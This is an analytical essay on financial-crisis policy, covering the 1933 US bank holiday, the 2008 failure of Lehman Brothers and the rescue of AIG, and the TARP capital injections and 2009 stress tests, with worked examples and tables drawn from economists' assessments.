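The public did not know about the telegram, but Silber shows that bankers understood the promise. He quotes a *New York Times* report that the government was guaranteeing deposits "not officially but morally". He has less evidence about ordinary depositors, most of whom did not read the *Times*. He relies partly on Raymond Moley, an adviser to Roosevelt, who recalled that the administration set out to convince business leaders first and the wider public through them.

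A similar combination had worked in 1914, when Treasury Secretary McAdoo acted as soon as war broke out in Europe. The four-month closure of the New York Stock Exchange kept foreign investors from selling American shares and taking the proceeds out of the country in gold. McAdoo also released about $386 million of emergency currency under a 1908 law that Congress had extended for a year only the previous December. The banks stayed open, so people could still make payments while the exchange was closed. Roosevelt's advisers used the 1908 law as the model for the new notes, and Silber argues that the law's success in 1914 made the promise of 1933 easier to believe.

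### Did it matter which banks stayed shut?

Currency alone could not rescue banks that were already insolvent. In *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021) give much of the credit to supervisors, arguing that supervisors made it credible that the other banks were sound by keeping some closed.

Silber doubts that anyone who understood finance could have trusted a one-week review of thousands of banks. Dighe replies that the public didn't know how rough the work was, and that even *The Wall Street Journal* did not question it. The review did let weak banks through. In September the chairman of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation told a meeting of bankers that half the banks represented there were insolvent. The agency eventually put $1.17 billion of capital into 6,105 banks. Depositors stayed calm in the meantime, which suggests that the review's credibility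 mattered more than its accuracy, at least while the government backed the banks and could repair them later.

Roosevelt told depositors that a bank opening later in the week was in exactly the same condition as one opening on Monday. Jaremski and colleagues find that deposits nevertheless grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that opened days or weeks later, and that the gap lasted a decade. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Silber's argument, because people who fully believed that every reopened bank was guaranteed would have had little reason to care when it reopened. But some depositors may simply have moved their business to the first bank that could serve them.

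Jaremski and colleagues conclude that governments can avoid stigma without rescuing all banks on equal terms. But in 1933 officials sorted the banks while all were closed, then strongly supported those they reopened. Identifying weak banks while depositors can still withdraw is much more dangerous.

### The gold explanation

Wigmore argues instead that calm returned because gold and foreign exchange controls stopped the withdrawals that had drained the New York Reserve Bank, and because devaluing the dollar by almost 60 per cent between April and July removed the reason to speculate against it. He shows that the big New York banks held $5.7 billion of highly liquid assets against $5.8 billion of demand deposits and borrowings from the Federal Reserve. They could have gone on paying in currency, but the Reserve Bank was running out of gold.

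This explains well why New York closed when it did but is less convincing about the reopening. The devaluation began only after 18 April, by which time most of the hoarded currency had come back. The gold controls came early enough to help, but a depositor who feared that her local bank would fail could still have kept paper money at home. The controls probably dealt with the run on the dollar, while the guarantee and the licensing of banks dealt with the run on the banks.

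### The costs

Americans could not withdraw or transfer their money for a week (Federal Reserve History, *Bank Holiday of 1933*). The Treasury had to write emergency rules so that food could still be distributed. Some places printed their own money, including Chico, California, whose notes appear in Financial History (2023).

For many people the disruption lasted much longer than a week. On 12 April, 4,215 banks with deposits of nearly $4 billion were still closed. Many small communities had no bank for months, and the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck warned of a continuing paralysis of rural business. Jaremski and colleagues find that counties whose banks reopened sooner did not recover measurably faster. They compared counties with one another, so their results cannot show how much the national closure harmed the country as a whole.

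The week-long national closure probably did much less economic damage than it would have done to a healthy banking system. Before Roosevelt acted, 28 states had already closed their banks and the others had closed some or restricted withdrawals, so the order stopped a system that was barely working.

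## The United States from August 2007 to September 2008: case-by-case rescues and the failure of Lehman Brothers

When panic returned to the United States in August 2007, banks made up slightly less than half of the financial system, so closing them would have left most of the panic unaddressed. Investment banks, money market funds, big insurers and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did much of the rest of the lending, without deposit insurance or routine access to Federal Reserve loans. Geithner writes that unless Congress passed a new law, a president facing a systemic crisis could do little more than shut the stock market and declare a bank holiday. For thirteen months officials met each failing firm or frozen market with a separate measure, until the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008.

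### Lending to banks, then to dealers

Truman (2019), in *International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis*, dates the start of the crisis to 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value the funds' American mortgage securities. Lenders did not know who else held such securities, and banks found it hard to borrow for more than a few days. The Federal Reserve made its emergency loans to banks cheaper and longer, but most American banks avoided them for fear of looking weak.

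In December the Federal Reserve tried to avoid this stigma with the Term Auction Facility, which auctioned a fixed sum to many banks at once so that bidding did not single out any bank as desperate. The first auction, on 17 December, offered $20 billion of 28-day loans. At the second, three days later, 73 bidders asked for $57.7 billion, nearly three times the amount on offer (Federal Reserve, 2007). Outstanding loans reached $493 billion in March 2009, according to SourceWatch's *Term Auction Facility ("TAF") (Fed)*.

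The auctions overcame the stigma, but the banks kept the cash because they had begun to protect their own capital and did not want to lend to weaker firms. Investment banks depended on such lending. They financed their holdings largely through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon, often the next day. By late February 2008, investment banks were struggling to borrow against anything except US Treasury securities.

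On 11 March, the Federal Reserve offered to lend dealers Treasuries, which private lenders would still accept as collateral. This program, the Term Securities Lending Facility, came too late to save Bear Stearns.

### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five big independent investment banks. On Friday 14 March the Federal Reserve lent it enough to survive until the weekend, through the commercial bank JPMorgan Chase. Geithner and his colleagues decided against a larger loan because they thought the money would only go to repaying Bear's existing lenders while its business collapsed. On Sunday the New York Reserve Bank agreed to take over $30 billion of Bear's assets so that JPMorgan would buy the firm. JPMorgan first offered $2 a share, later raised its offer to $10, and agreed to absorb the first $1 billion of any loss on those assets.

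The Federal Reserve made the loan under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed it to lend to firms other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", provided the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank making it. It had last used this power in the 1930s, for 123 loans totalling $1.5 million. Officials judged that Bear's assets would probably repay the loan if held through the recession. This judgement depended on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed about two-thirds of the portfolio and needed a rescue themselves six months later.

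That Sunday the Federal Reserve also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which lent directly to the remaining investment banks and other large dealers. It was supposed to stop lenders from running on the next firm. Swagel, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that his colleagues and many Wall Street economists thought the facility had removed the risk of another sudden collapse.

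Bear Stearns kept losing lenders and customers after JPMorgan announced the purchase, because Bear's shareholders might still reject the deal. The losses stopped only when JPMorgan gave a fully credible guarantee of Bear's debts. Lehman could now borrow from the Federal Reserve, yet its funding kept eroding through the spring and summer. Its lenders knew that it could raise cash against good collateral, but they doubted that its assets were worth as much as it claimed, and a lending facility could not resolve that doubt.

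### Paulson's "bazooka"

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had private shareholders and a public purpose, bought home loans and guaranteed mortgage securities. Investors around the world treated their roughly $5 trillion of obligations as almost as safe as US government debt, although the government had never promised to back them. In early July 2008 their share prices fell and their borrowing costs rose. IndyMac, a California lender with about $32 billion of assets, failed on 11 July.

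Two days later Treasury Secretary Paulson asked Congress for the power to lend to both companies and to buy their securities and shares. The power would last until the end of 2009, with no limit except the legal ceiling on federal debt. At a hearing on 15 July he compared it to a bazooka, arguing that if people knew he had one, he might never have to use it. This is the same reasoning as putting money in the window. Congress passed the law on 30 July. Less than six weeks later, on 7 September, the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury used the new power to promise up to $100 billion of capital to each.

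The main reason is that the companies were insolvent. Paulson had requested the power on the assumption that investors had lost confidence in them and that a show of support would restore it. On 28 July he told his staff to find out whether that was true. A team from the investment bank Morgan Stanley examined the books and reported in August that both companies appeared deeply insolvent. In July their regulator had still called them adequately capitalised, under rules that counted tax benefits they could use only if they became profitable again. As with the example bank whose loans would pay only 90, a credit line could not make up the shortfall, and the power to inject capital could help only if Paulson used it.

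Lenders kept financing the companies in the meantime. The spread between Fannie Mae's five-year debt and Treasuries rose from about 65 basis points in early June to 94 on 5 September, which made borrowing more expensive but still possible. But the companies' shares kept falling. Swagel infers that investors mostly believed the government would support the debt but did not believe the companies were solvent.

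The new power may also have pushed the shares down. It protected lenders but exposed shareholders to a rescue on whatever terms the Treasury chose. In September those terms gave the government 79.9 per cent of each company and nearly wiped out the existing owners. Potential investors could already see that risk in August, which made private capital harder to raise just as the companies needed it.

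The episode is therefore weaker evidence against Paulson's argument than it first appears. The promise of support kept most lenders from pulling out for eight weeks, but it could not make up for losses the companies had already suffered. It was also incomplete. Congress had not made the companies' debts full obligations of the United States, and the Treasury explained its $100 billion commitments so poorly that some investors did not recognise them as a guarantee. Paulson concluded that his July announcement had left too much unresolved. On 17 September he told his staff that their actions should now be "decisive and overwhelming".

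### Lehman, AIG and the money market funds

Lehman was already bankrupt by then. The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had prevented a default, but it had also made investors wonder which other firms were hiding losses on property. During the week of 8 September, lenders stopped renewing Lehman's repos, and JPMorgan, which handled many of them, demanded more collateral. By Friday the firm had almost no cash.

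Officials spent the weekend at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looking for a buyer. Bank of America considered Lehman but instead bought Merrill Lynch, another investment bank, for about $50 billion. The British bank Barclays was willing to buy Lehman without about $50 billion of its assets, which a group of other banks tentatively agreed to finance. But Barclays also had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the purchase was complete, and British regulators would not waive a rule requiring its shareholders to vote on the guarantee first, which would have taken 30 to 60 days. The Federal Reserve's lawyers concluded that the Fed had no power to provide the guarantee itself. Lehman's holding company filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning.

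On Tuesday, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurer with $1 trillion of assets, and took the right to 79.9 per cent of its shares. AIG had insured other firms' securities against default, and those firms were demanding collateral that it could not provide. Officials feared that its failure would damage banks, other insurance customers and retirement savings. The loan prevented a default but was too small, and the government's total commitment grew to $185 billion before AIG stabilised. Geithner puts the taxpayers' eventual profit at $23 billion.

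The rescue of AIG did not protect money market funds. Savers and companies used these funds like bank accounts because each share was supposed to stay worth $1. The funds bought commercial paper, short-term debt that large companies use to cover bills and wages. One fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's paper. On 16 September its shares fell below $1, and investors withdrew about $230 billion from money market funds in the week after Lehman's bankruptcy.

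The funds stopped buying commercial paper to keep cash for further withdrawals. Between 12 and 19 September, daily issuance of paper maturing in more than 80 days fell from $13.7 billion to $2.4 billion. Industrial companies called the Treasury to say they might not be able to pay their staff.

On Friday 19 September the Treasury guaranteed the money market funds, and the Federal Reserve began lending against the paper the funds needed to sell. According to Swagel, no other fund failed after that. Banks complained, however, that savers would now move deposits into the funds. Swagel remarks that a blanket guarantee of previously unguaranteed assets seemed merely incremental that week. On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke had asked congressional leaders for what became a $700 billion rescue programme.

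### Could the Federal Reserve have lent to Lehman?

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson say they wanted to save Lehman but had no lawful way to do it. The Federal Reserve could lend only against adequate collateral, and they say Lehman had too little. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, that a rescue would have meant "breaking the law".

The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), which draws on the emails, documents and interviews that the commission and Lehman's bankruptcy examiner gathered. Federal Reserve staff studied Lehman's need for cash from March until 13 September, but Ball finds no sign that they established a shortage of collateral or that anyone raised a legal obstacle. On 23 September, Bernanke told Congress that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare.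 He first gave the collateral explanation on 7 October, and he later said he regretted the earlier testimony. When the commission asked him how large the shortfall was in dollars, he did not answer. Thomas Baxter, the New York Reserve Bank's general counsel, testified that the Reserve Bank had "never seriously considered" a loan to Lehman's holding company.

Ball also does the calculation himself. He values Lehman's assets at about $570 billion and puts its debts at about the same. Of those debts, $115 billion were long-term and unsecured, so these creditors could not demand their money for at least a year. In the worst possible run, every other creditor would leave at once, and Lehman would have to borrow

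570 − 115 = $455 billion

against assets of $570 billion. The assets could lose a fifth of their value before they failed to cover the loan. Ball thinks a more realistic loan of $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility accepted as collateral.

A firm can therefore be insolvent and still have enough collateral. Its long-term creditors cannot run, and they absorb losses before a secured lender does. Section 13(3), as it stood in 2008, did not require borrowers to be solvent. Whether Lehman had enough collateral depends on the size of its losses, and Geithner lists widely varying estimates. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, put Lehman's net worth at minus $5 billion. Duff & Phelps, advisers to the bankruptcy examiner, put it at about minus $35 billion,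 and the economists Cline and Gagnon at between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion. The last column below applies each estimate to Ball's worst case.

| Estimate by | Lehman's net worth ($ billion) | Collateral left after a loan of $455 billion ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | −2 to +13 | 113 to 128 |
| FDIC | −5 | 110 |
| Duff & Phelps | −35 | 80 |
| Cline and Gagnon | −200 to −100 | −85 to 15 |

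Cline and Gagnon's estimate is the only one under which the Federal Reserve would have had little or no protection. But all these estimates assume the assets had a fixed value, and Geithner objects that the run itself would have reduced it. The Federal Reserve might have paid departing creditors $500 billion and ended up liquidating a ruined business, many of whose assets already secured other debts. Geithner makes a good argument that a loan would not have saved the firm, but it explains less convincingly why nobody calculated whether a smaller loan was lawful.

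The Federal Reserve's treatment of similar firms makes its explanation harder to accept. It lent to Lehman's New York securities business for several days after the bankruptcy but refused to let the London business borrow, which pushed the parent company into default. A week later, it allowed the London businesses of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to borrow from the same facility. Geithner points out that both firms had to raise private capital and remained close to failure until they received government capital and guarantees in October. So the Federal Reserve's loans did not make the two firms safe, but they helped keep them open until that support arrived.

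Swagel, who saw events from inside the Treasury, partly supports each side. He thinks the Federal Reserve could in principle have lent against Lehman's free assets, much as it did for AIG, and that this would not have saved Lehman but might have allowed a more orderly end. He also recalls that 15 September felt like a good day at the Treasury because officials had let the market work, which fits Ball's conclusion that they underestimated the damage. Ball also sees a political motive. Paulson took charge of the decision although it legally belonged to the Federal Reserve, and he had said "I can't be Mr. Bailout" after criticism of the earlier rescues.

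The economists Cecchetti and Schoenholtz defend the decision not to lend to Lehman in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*. They think Lehman was probably insolvent, since it showed its books to investors around the world and almost none wanted to buy. A loan to an insolvent firm lets its short-term creditors get their money out at the expense of its bondholders, and they believe only elected officials should make that choice. Such a loan would also increase the stigma of borrowing from the Federal Reserve, because investors would suspect that any firm that did so was insolvent too.

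They also doubt that saving Lehman would have prevented the wider crisis. By one academic measure, American financial firms had a capital shortfall of more than $900 billion at the end of July 2008, which exceeded the combined capital of the 25 largest domestic banks. Lehman's shortfall was not among the ten largest. Several larger firms would probably have needed help soon afterwards.

The lack of buyers is only moderate evidence that Lehman was insolvent, because few firms could have bought a large investment bank that month, and Barclays nearly did. The point about the rest of the system is much harder to answer. Still, a delay could have helped. Ball suggests that Barclays might have completed its purchase after a shareholder vote, or that Lehman might have closed gradually. He is probably right that the Federal Reserve could lawfully have kept Lehman open for some weeks. Whether this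 would have eased the panic depends on how the government used the time, and Congress might have been even less willing to act if Lehman had survived.

### Did Lehman's failure do the most harm?

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, argues that unpredictable policy and the way officials presented the rescue plan did more harm than Lehman's failure. Within six months, the government had protected Bear Stearns's creditors, but not Lehman's, and then protected AIG's. Paulson and Bernanke then told Congress that the financial system was close to collapse and sent it a three-page request for $700 billion that would have barred courts from reviewing how the Treasury used the money.

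If Taylor is right, market stress should have risen modestly after 15 September and sharply after officials began to present their plan. They met congressional leaders on the evening of 18 September, sent the proposal on 20 September and testified on 23 and 24 September. Swagel gives enough figures for a rough test. In the table, the VIX is an index of the stock market swings that option traders expect, and the bank lending premium is the interest rate on one-month loans between banks minus the expected overnight rate.

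| Date in 2008 | Event | Measure of stress |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Last trading day before Lehman's bankruptcy | Overnight rate on asset-backed commercial paper: 2.4% |
| 17 September | Day after the AIG loan | The same rate: 5.7% |
| 19 September | Treasury guarantees money market funds | VIX: about 30 |
| 29 September | House of Representatives rejects the plan | S&P 500 share index falls almost 9% in a day |
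| 3 October | Congress passes an amended plan | VIX: 45; bank lending premium: about 250 basis points |
| 10 October | End of the following week | VIX: 70; bank lending premium: nearly 350 basis points |

The broad measures did get much worse after the plan became public, as Taylor's reading predicts. But the commercial paper market froze and the run on money market funds began within two days of Lehman's bankruptcy, before anyone had proposed the plan. The VIX reading of 30 on 19 September also reflects more than the harm from Lehman, because by then the Treasury had guaranteed the funds, and shares had risen strongly the previous afternoon when Senator Charles Schumer said that officials were working on a comprehensive solution. It is hard to reconcile Taylor's reading with the fact that the first news of a large rescue pushed prices up.

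Prices then fell when the House rejected the plan and kept falling after Congress passed it. Investors may have disliked the plan, doubted that buying assets would work, or reacted to the troubles at two large banks, Washington Mutual and Wachovia, which came at about the same time. We cannot separate these causes by timing alone.

Swagel nevertheless concedes an important part of Taylor's case. Officials believed that Congress would act only if they could honestly warn of an imminent disaster, and he thinks their warning must have contributed to the sudden halt in household and business spending. But he expects that if they had supported only the money market funds and commercial paper, without asking for $700 billion, markets would have locked up anyway, perhaps sooner, because other institutions were weakening.

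It is also difficult to treat unpredictable policy and Lehman's failure as competing explanations for the panic, because the failure was itself the biggest surprise. Foreign investors in particular had expected a rescue. Geithner accepts that the bankruptcy changed beliefs about whom the government would save, but he doesn't think this was its most important effect. He notes that AIG, Merrill Lynch, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac nearly collapsed at roughly the same time as Lehman, and not because of it. The panic also worsened after the government rescued Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG, because each rescue revealed that a firm thought to be safe had been close to failure.

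### Were the small steps a mistake or a constraint?

Judge, the legal scholar who proposes a standing power to guarantee short-term debts, argues in *The First Year* that the Federal Reserve could have done much more from August 2007. A healthy firm with good collateral can normally borrow from private lenders. If cash stays scarce for months despite heavy central bank lending, it is probably because lenders cannot tell who holds the losses or because they suspect that borrowers have too little capital. More lending relieves the cash shortage but lets these problems grow.

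Judge thinks the Federal Reserve should have used its control over scarce cash to bargain with borrowers. It could have asked them for information about their exposures, passed what the market needed to know to investors and other regulators, and pressed for more capital. She considers the first year decisive because officials had a warning and still had time to act. By September 2008, they could only let dangerous firms fail or rescue them without knowing what they were taking on.

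The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac case supports Judge's proposal. A team of outside bankers needed only a few weeks to find losses that the companies' own regulator had missed, but Paulson sent them in only after he had publicly committed the government to supporting both companies. The Lehman case is less encouraging. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the New York Reserve Bank sent teams to monitor the four remaining investment banks and, together with the Treasury, urged Lehman to raise capital or find a partner. They watched Lehman lose funding all summer but could not make it act. Judge lists this problem, that information does not ensure action, among the drawbacks of her proposal. Her approach would probably have worked best in late 2007, when several large banks and investment banks could still raise private money.

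Geithner puts more weight on the limits of the law. In 2007 no part of the US government could put capital into banks or other financial firms in the way it later did. The FDIC could take over a failing bank and guarantee its debts, but nobody could do this for an investment bank. The Federal Reserve could buy only a narrow range of securities. Section 13(3) made early action difficult because it let the Federal Reserve lend only to borrowers that could not get adequate credit elsewhere. Some of Geithner's colleagues wanted to do less and leave the problem to Congress. He shared their worry that Federal Reserve lending could hide how serious the crisis was and delay a political response, but he thought holding back was worse.

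Better options existed on paper. In March and April 2008 Swagel and his Treasury colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do in an emergency. It proposed that the government buy bad assets, insure them, put capital into banks or refinance risky mortgages. They envisaged a $500 billion fund, twice the estimated $250 billion that American financial institutions would lose on mortgage securities. The memo went through more than a dozen drafts at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Nobody sent it to Congress, because the economy was still growing and Swagel and Kashkari saw no chance of approval. They expected Congress to agree only when the financial system was on the verge of collapse, when it might be too late.

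Congress would very probably have refused if the Treasury had asked in April, since the House voted down the rescue plan even two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy. Swagel believes that a plan to put capital into banks would not have won a single Republican vote in the House, even in September. Congress did give Paulson sweeping powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in only seventeen days, but those companies financed ordinary home loans and their trouble was already visible.

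Officials may also have asked for less because they did not think they needed more. Truman describes almost two years in which policymakers did not recognise the crisis. Finance ministers of the leading economies issued a reassuring statement in October 2007, and in June 2008 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, was still recommending higher interest rates to fight inflation. Some market signals encouraged this calm. The VIX rose in August 2007, fell back and did not climb further until September 2008. But the cost of insuring the debts of major banks against default rose from August 2007 and jumped in March 2008, and officials could have taken this as a warning.

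The lack of capital and broad guarantees before October 2008 was therefore mostly the result of constraints on officials. Those constraints make it harder to excuse other failures, including the late search for information about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the refusal to lend to Lehman's London business. The Treasury could also do more than its officials had assumed. Its guarantee of the money market funds on 19 September needed no new law, because it used an existing emergency reserve, the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Swagel finds it hard to see how the Treasury could have predicted the losses at the Reserve Primary Fund, but he accepts that it might have foreseen how unprepared foreign investors were for Lehman's collapse.

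## The United States from October 2008 to May 2009: capital, guarantees and stress tests

The $700 billion rescue plan, which the House had first rejected, became law on 3 October 2008. It created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which finally let the Treasury put capital into financial firms. Paulson had told Congress that he would buy bad mortgage securities from banks, but within two weeks he was buying shares in the banks instead. The panic eased, came back in early 2009 and faded that spring, while the government ran public stress tests on the biggest banks and promised to supply any capital they could not raise themselves.

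### From bad assets to bank shares

Neither Paulson's team nor its successors solved the problem of what to pay for bad assets. Suppose a bank values some loans at 100 on its books. The loans will eventually pay 80 but would sell for only 60 in a panic. If the government pays 60, the bank must record a loss of 40, so it refuses to sell. If the government pays 100, it gives 20 to the bank's owners. Even a price of 80 leaves the bank with less capital than it had reported, and during a panic nobody knows that 80 is right. If the government buys new shares in the bank instead, it adds capital directly, and each dollar supports more lending. For a bank that needs $8 of capital for every $100 of loans, $8 of new capital supports $100 of lending, while $8 of asset purchases removes only $8 of loans.

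The law made the switch possible by defining "troubled asset" broadly. Besides mortgages and mortgage securities, the term covered any financial instrument that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman, thought it necessary to buy (CBO 2024). Judge objects in *Guarantor of Last Resort* that Congress therefore had no meaningful part in choosing the method the Treasury used.

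On 13 October, Paulson told the heads of nine of the largest financial firms that they should all take government capital, $125 billion altogether. He had no clear way to compel them. Liang, McConnell and Swagel (2018) point out in *Evidence on Outcomes*, a Brookings Institution review, that regulators could not force capital on a bank that met its minimum requirements. Paulson had good reason to want all nine to accept, because if only the weak banks had done so, the money would have carried the same stigma as the Federal Reserve's emergency loans. The Treasury eventually put $205 billion into 707 institutions.

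The same package included an FDIC guarantee that went well beyond ordinary deposit insurance. It fully covered the non-interest-bearing accounts that businesses use to pay wages and bills, whose balances often exceed the insurance limit. It also guaranteed, until mid-2012, new debt that banks issued to replace maturing debt. The FDIC enrolled every eligible bank automatically, let banks opt out and charged fees to those that stayed. Judge reports that the guarantee covered more than $800 billion of deposits in 2009 and, at its peak, $345.8 billion of bank debt. Overall, the fees exceeded the losses, although the deposit part lost money.

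The guarantee and the capital depended on each other. If the Treasury first restores an insolvent bank's capital, the FDIC can guarantee payment to all the bank's creditors without expecting to pay any of them. The FDIC introduced its guarantee only once TARP capital was available.

### The panic returns

The package quickly reduced the premium that banks paid to borrow from one another and the cost of insuring their debts against default. But the economy was shrinking at an annual rate of 8.4 per cent, and as people lost their jobs, more of them would default on their loans. Between the November election and the January inauguration, officials had to rescue Citigroup and Bank of America again. The two banks received another $40 billion from TARP, and the government promised to absorb losses beyond an agreed level on $306 billion of Citigroup's assets and $118 billion of Bank of America's.

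These asset guarantees were very hard to carry out. In *Bank Capital, Phase 2* (2018), Clark, Kabaker and Sachs, three officials who worked on the 2009 response, recall trying to price thousands of securities fairly and decide what counted as a loss. The Bank of America guarantee never took effect, and the Treasury never had to pay on Citigroup's.

Bank shares kept falling until early 2009, partly because TARP, which had seemed enormous in October, no longer looked large beside the possible losses. The IMF and some private analysts thought American financial institutions might lose up to $2 trillion. In late 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York privately estimated that the banks might need another $290 billion of capital if the economy worsened, and $684 billion in an extreme case. The incoming administration had only $250 billion to $300 billion of TARP money left.

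Investors also doubted the capital the banks had already received. To avoid controlling the banks, Paulson had bought preferred shares, which carried no votes. Their dividend would rise after five years, which gave banks a strong reason to repay the government before then. Clark and colleagues explain that investors therefore came to see the money as a loan and wanted to know how much common equity each bank had, because common shareholders bear losses first and cannot ask for their money back.

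The new administration added to the uncertainty. During the transition, some of its members had discussed nationalising banks and imposing losses on creditors, and the rumours pushed bank shares down further. On 10 February Geithner, now Treasury secretary, presented a plan with few details, and the S&P 500 share index fell by nearly 5 per cent. The officials who wrote the plan concede that its first outline caused renewed worry.

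### How the stress tests worked

Geithner's plan centered on an examination of the 19 American banks with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held over two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve led it, with more than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts from three agencies. The Treasury stayed out so that nobody could accuse it of arranging the results.

The Federal Reserve wrote two economic scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, output fell by 3.3 per cent in the first year and barely grew in the second, unemployment reached 10.3 per cent, and house prices fell by 22 per cent and then another 7 per cent. The Federal Reserve described this scenario as severe but plausible, and worse than most forecasters expected.

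Supervisors did not have their own models for every bank, so they gave each bank the scenarios, told it to estimate its own losses and income, and then corrected the estimates. Economists at the agencies had worked out a likely range of losses for each kind of loan, and a bank whose estimate fell well outside the range had to justify it with data. Because supervisors saw all 19 banks at once, they could apply the same loss to the same kind of loan at every bank. Together, the banks forecast that they would earn more in a deep recession than in any past period of that length, so supervisors told them to assume no more than they had earned in 2008 unless they had compelling evidence. Five banks with large trading businesses also had to show that they could survive a sudden fall in market prices.

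For ordinary loans, the tests counted the payments that borrowers would miss over the two years, rather than using panic prices. Even so, the projected losses came to $600 billion. The banks would lose more than 9 per cent of their loans, a higher rate than in the Great Depression.

Each bank had to finish the harsh scenario with common equity worth at least 4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Suppose a bank has $1,000 of such assets and $50 of common equity, and would earn $40 and lose $70 over the two years. Leaving taxes aside, it would end with

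50 + 40 − 70 = $20,

or 2 per cent. It needs $40 and must therefore raise $20. Supervisors fixed this requirement in dollars for a good reason. If they had asked only for a ratio of 4 per cent, the bank could have met it by cutting its assets to $500, and 19 banks doing that together would have deepened the recession.

The last part was the backstop, the Treasury's promise to buy as much capital as any bank needed but could not raise within six months. The government would buy preferred shares that could turn into common shares, at a price fixed slightly below the market price of 9 February. The fixed price protected private investors. If the example bank has 10 shares and the fixed price is $4, the government's $20 buys 5 shares, and the existing owners keep two-thirds of the bank. Without a fixed price, the shares might fall to $1 before the government bought. Its $20 would then buy 20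 shares and leave the existing owners with a third. Investors who feared that outcome would refuse to buy shares.

Only about $100 billion of TARP money was still uncommitted, so the promise to supply unlimited capital depended on other sources too. Banks could convert the $200 billion of preferred shares that the government already owned into common equity. They could also ask their junior creditors to exchange about $300 billion of subordinated debt and other preferred shares. Clark and colleagues therefore count $600 billion of capacity in total. In late February, for example, the Treasury agreed to convert up to $25 billion of its Citigroup preferred shares at $3.25 a share, provided that private holders converted an equal amount at the same price.

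On 7 May the regulators published the results for each bank. Excluding GMAC, a car lender that the government was rescuing separately, nine of the 18 banks needed more common equity, $178 billion in total. They covered it with earnings, conversions and new shares, and the Treasury closed its backstop without making any investments. Clark and colleagues credit private markets with the whole amount, but it included the Citigroup conversion, part of which was public money invested the previous autumn that would now absorb losses first.

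### Why publishing weaknesses did not start a run

Bank supervisors had kept their findings secret for decades, and some feared that publishing them would lead depositors to run from the weaker banks. Their fear was reasonable, because public bad news can set off a run and the banks under review were open, unlike those reviewed in 1933.

Two promises reduced the danger. The FDIC was guaranteeing large deposits and new bank debt, so many creditors had no need to study the results. And a bank that failed the test would get capital from investors or the Treasury, so when the example bank's gap of $20 was published, its creditors knew that $20 of new capital was coming. Before the test, they knew only that some large banks were short of capital and that the shortage might be enormous. Banks with no gap benefited too, because their lenders could stop suspecting that they were short of capital.

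The results had to look harsh for anyone to believe them, and they did give investors new information. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Morgan and co-authors, who found that the shares of banks with capital gaps did worse after the announcement, after adjusting for the gaps investors had expected. But creditors did not run, and bank borrowing premiums and the cost of insuring bank debt both fell.

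It is harder to say how much of the recovery the tests caused, since several indicators of stress had been falling through the first half of 2009. Clark and colleagues date the turn in mortgage securities to late March, when the Treasury announced that it would buy them jointly with private investors. The scheme, together with Federal Reserve loans, was supposed to support up to $1 trillion of purchases, but the joint funds eventually had $24 billion to spend. Investors may have anticipated good test results in May, or they may have responded to these other measures and to the stimulus law of February.

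### What the rescue gained and cost

*Paulson's Gift* (Veronesi and Zingales, 2009), the best-known estimate of what the October package achieved, examines whether the package created value or only moved money from taxpayers to banks. The sample was the ten largest commercial banks and three former investment banks, according to an article of the same title from Chicago Booth, Veronesi and Zingales's own business school. They estimate that the announcement raised the value of these firms' shares, debts and other obligations by $130 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $21 billion to $44 billion. That leaves a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. They attribute this benefit to a lower chance of bankruptcy, which they think would have destroyed 22 per cent of a firm's value.

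The net figure is much less certain than this range suggests. In the first version of the paper, a few weeks after the event, Veronesi and Zingales (2008) put the gain at $133 billion and the cost at $112 billion to $135 billion, and concluded that the plan had created no value. The estimated gain hardly changed between the two versions, and the difference in the net figure came from the price they put on the risk taxpayers had taken.

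The gains were also uneven. The published version, *Paulson's Gift* (2010), identifies the bondholders of the three former investment banks and of Citigroup as the big winners, and taxpayers and JPMorgan's shareholders as the losers. Strong banks had little to gain from joining, which helps explain why Paulson had to press all nine firms.

CBO's final accounting measures what the government got back. It leaves out one programme of about $1 billion that made no significant gain or loss.

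| Use of TARP money | Paid out ($ billion) | Gain (+) or cost (−) to the government ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for banks | 205 | +16 |
| Extra aid for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | +8 |
| AIG | 68 | −15 |
| Car industry | 80 | −12 |
| Support for securities markets | 19 | +3 |
| Help for mortgage borrowers | 31 | −31 |
| Total | 444 | −31 |

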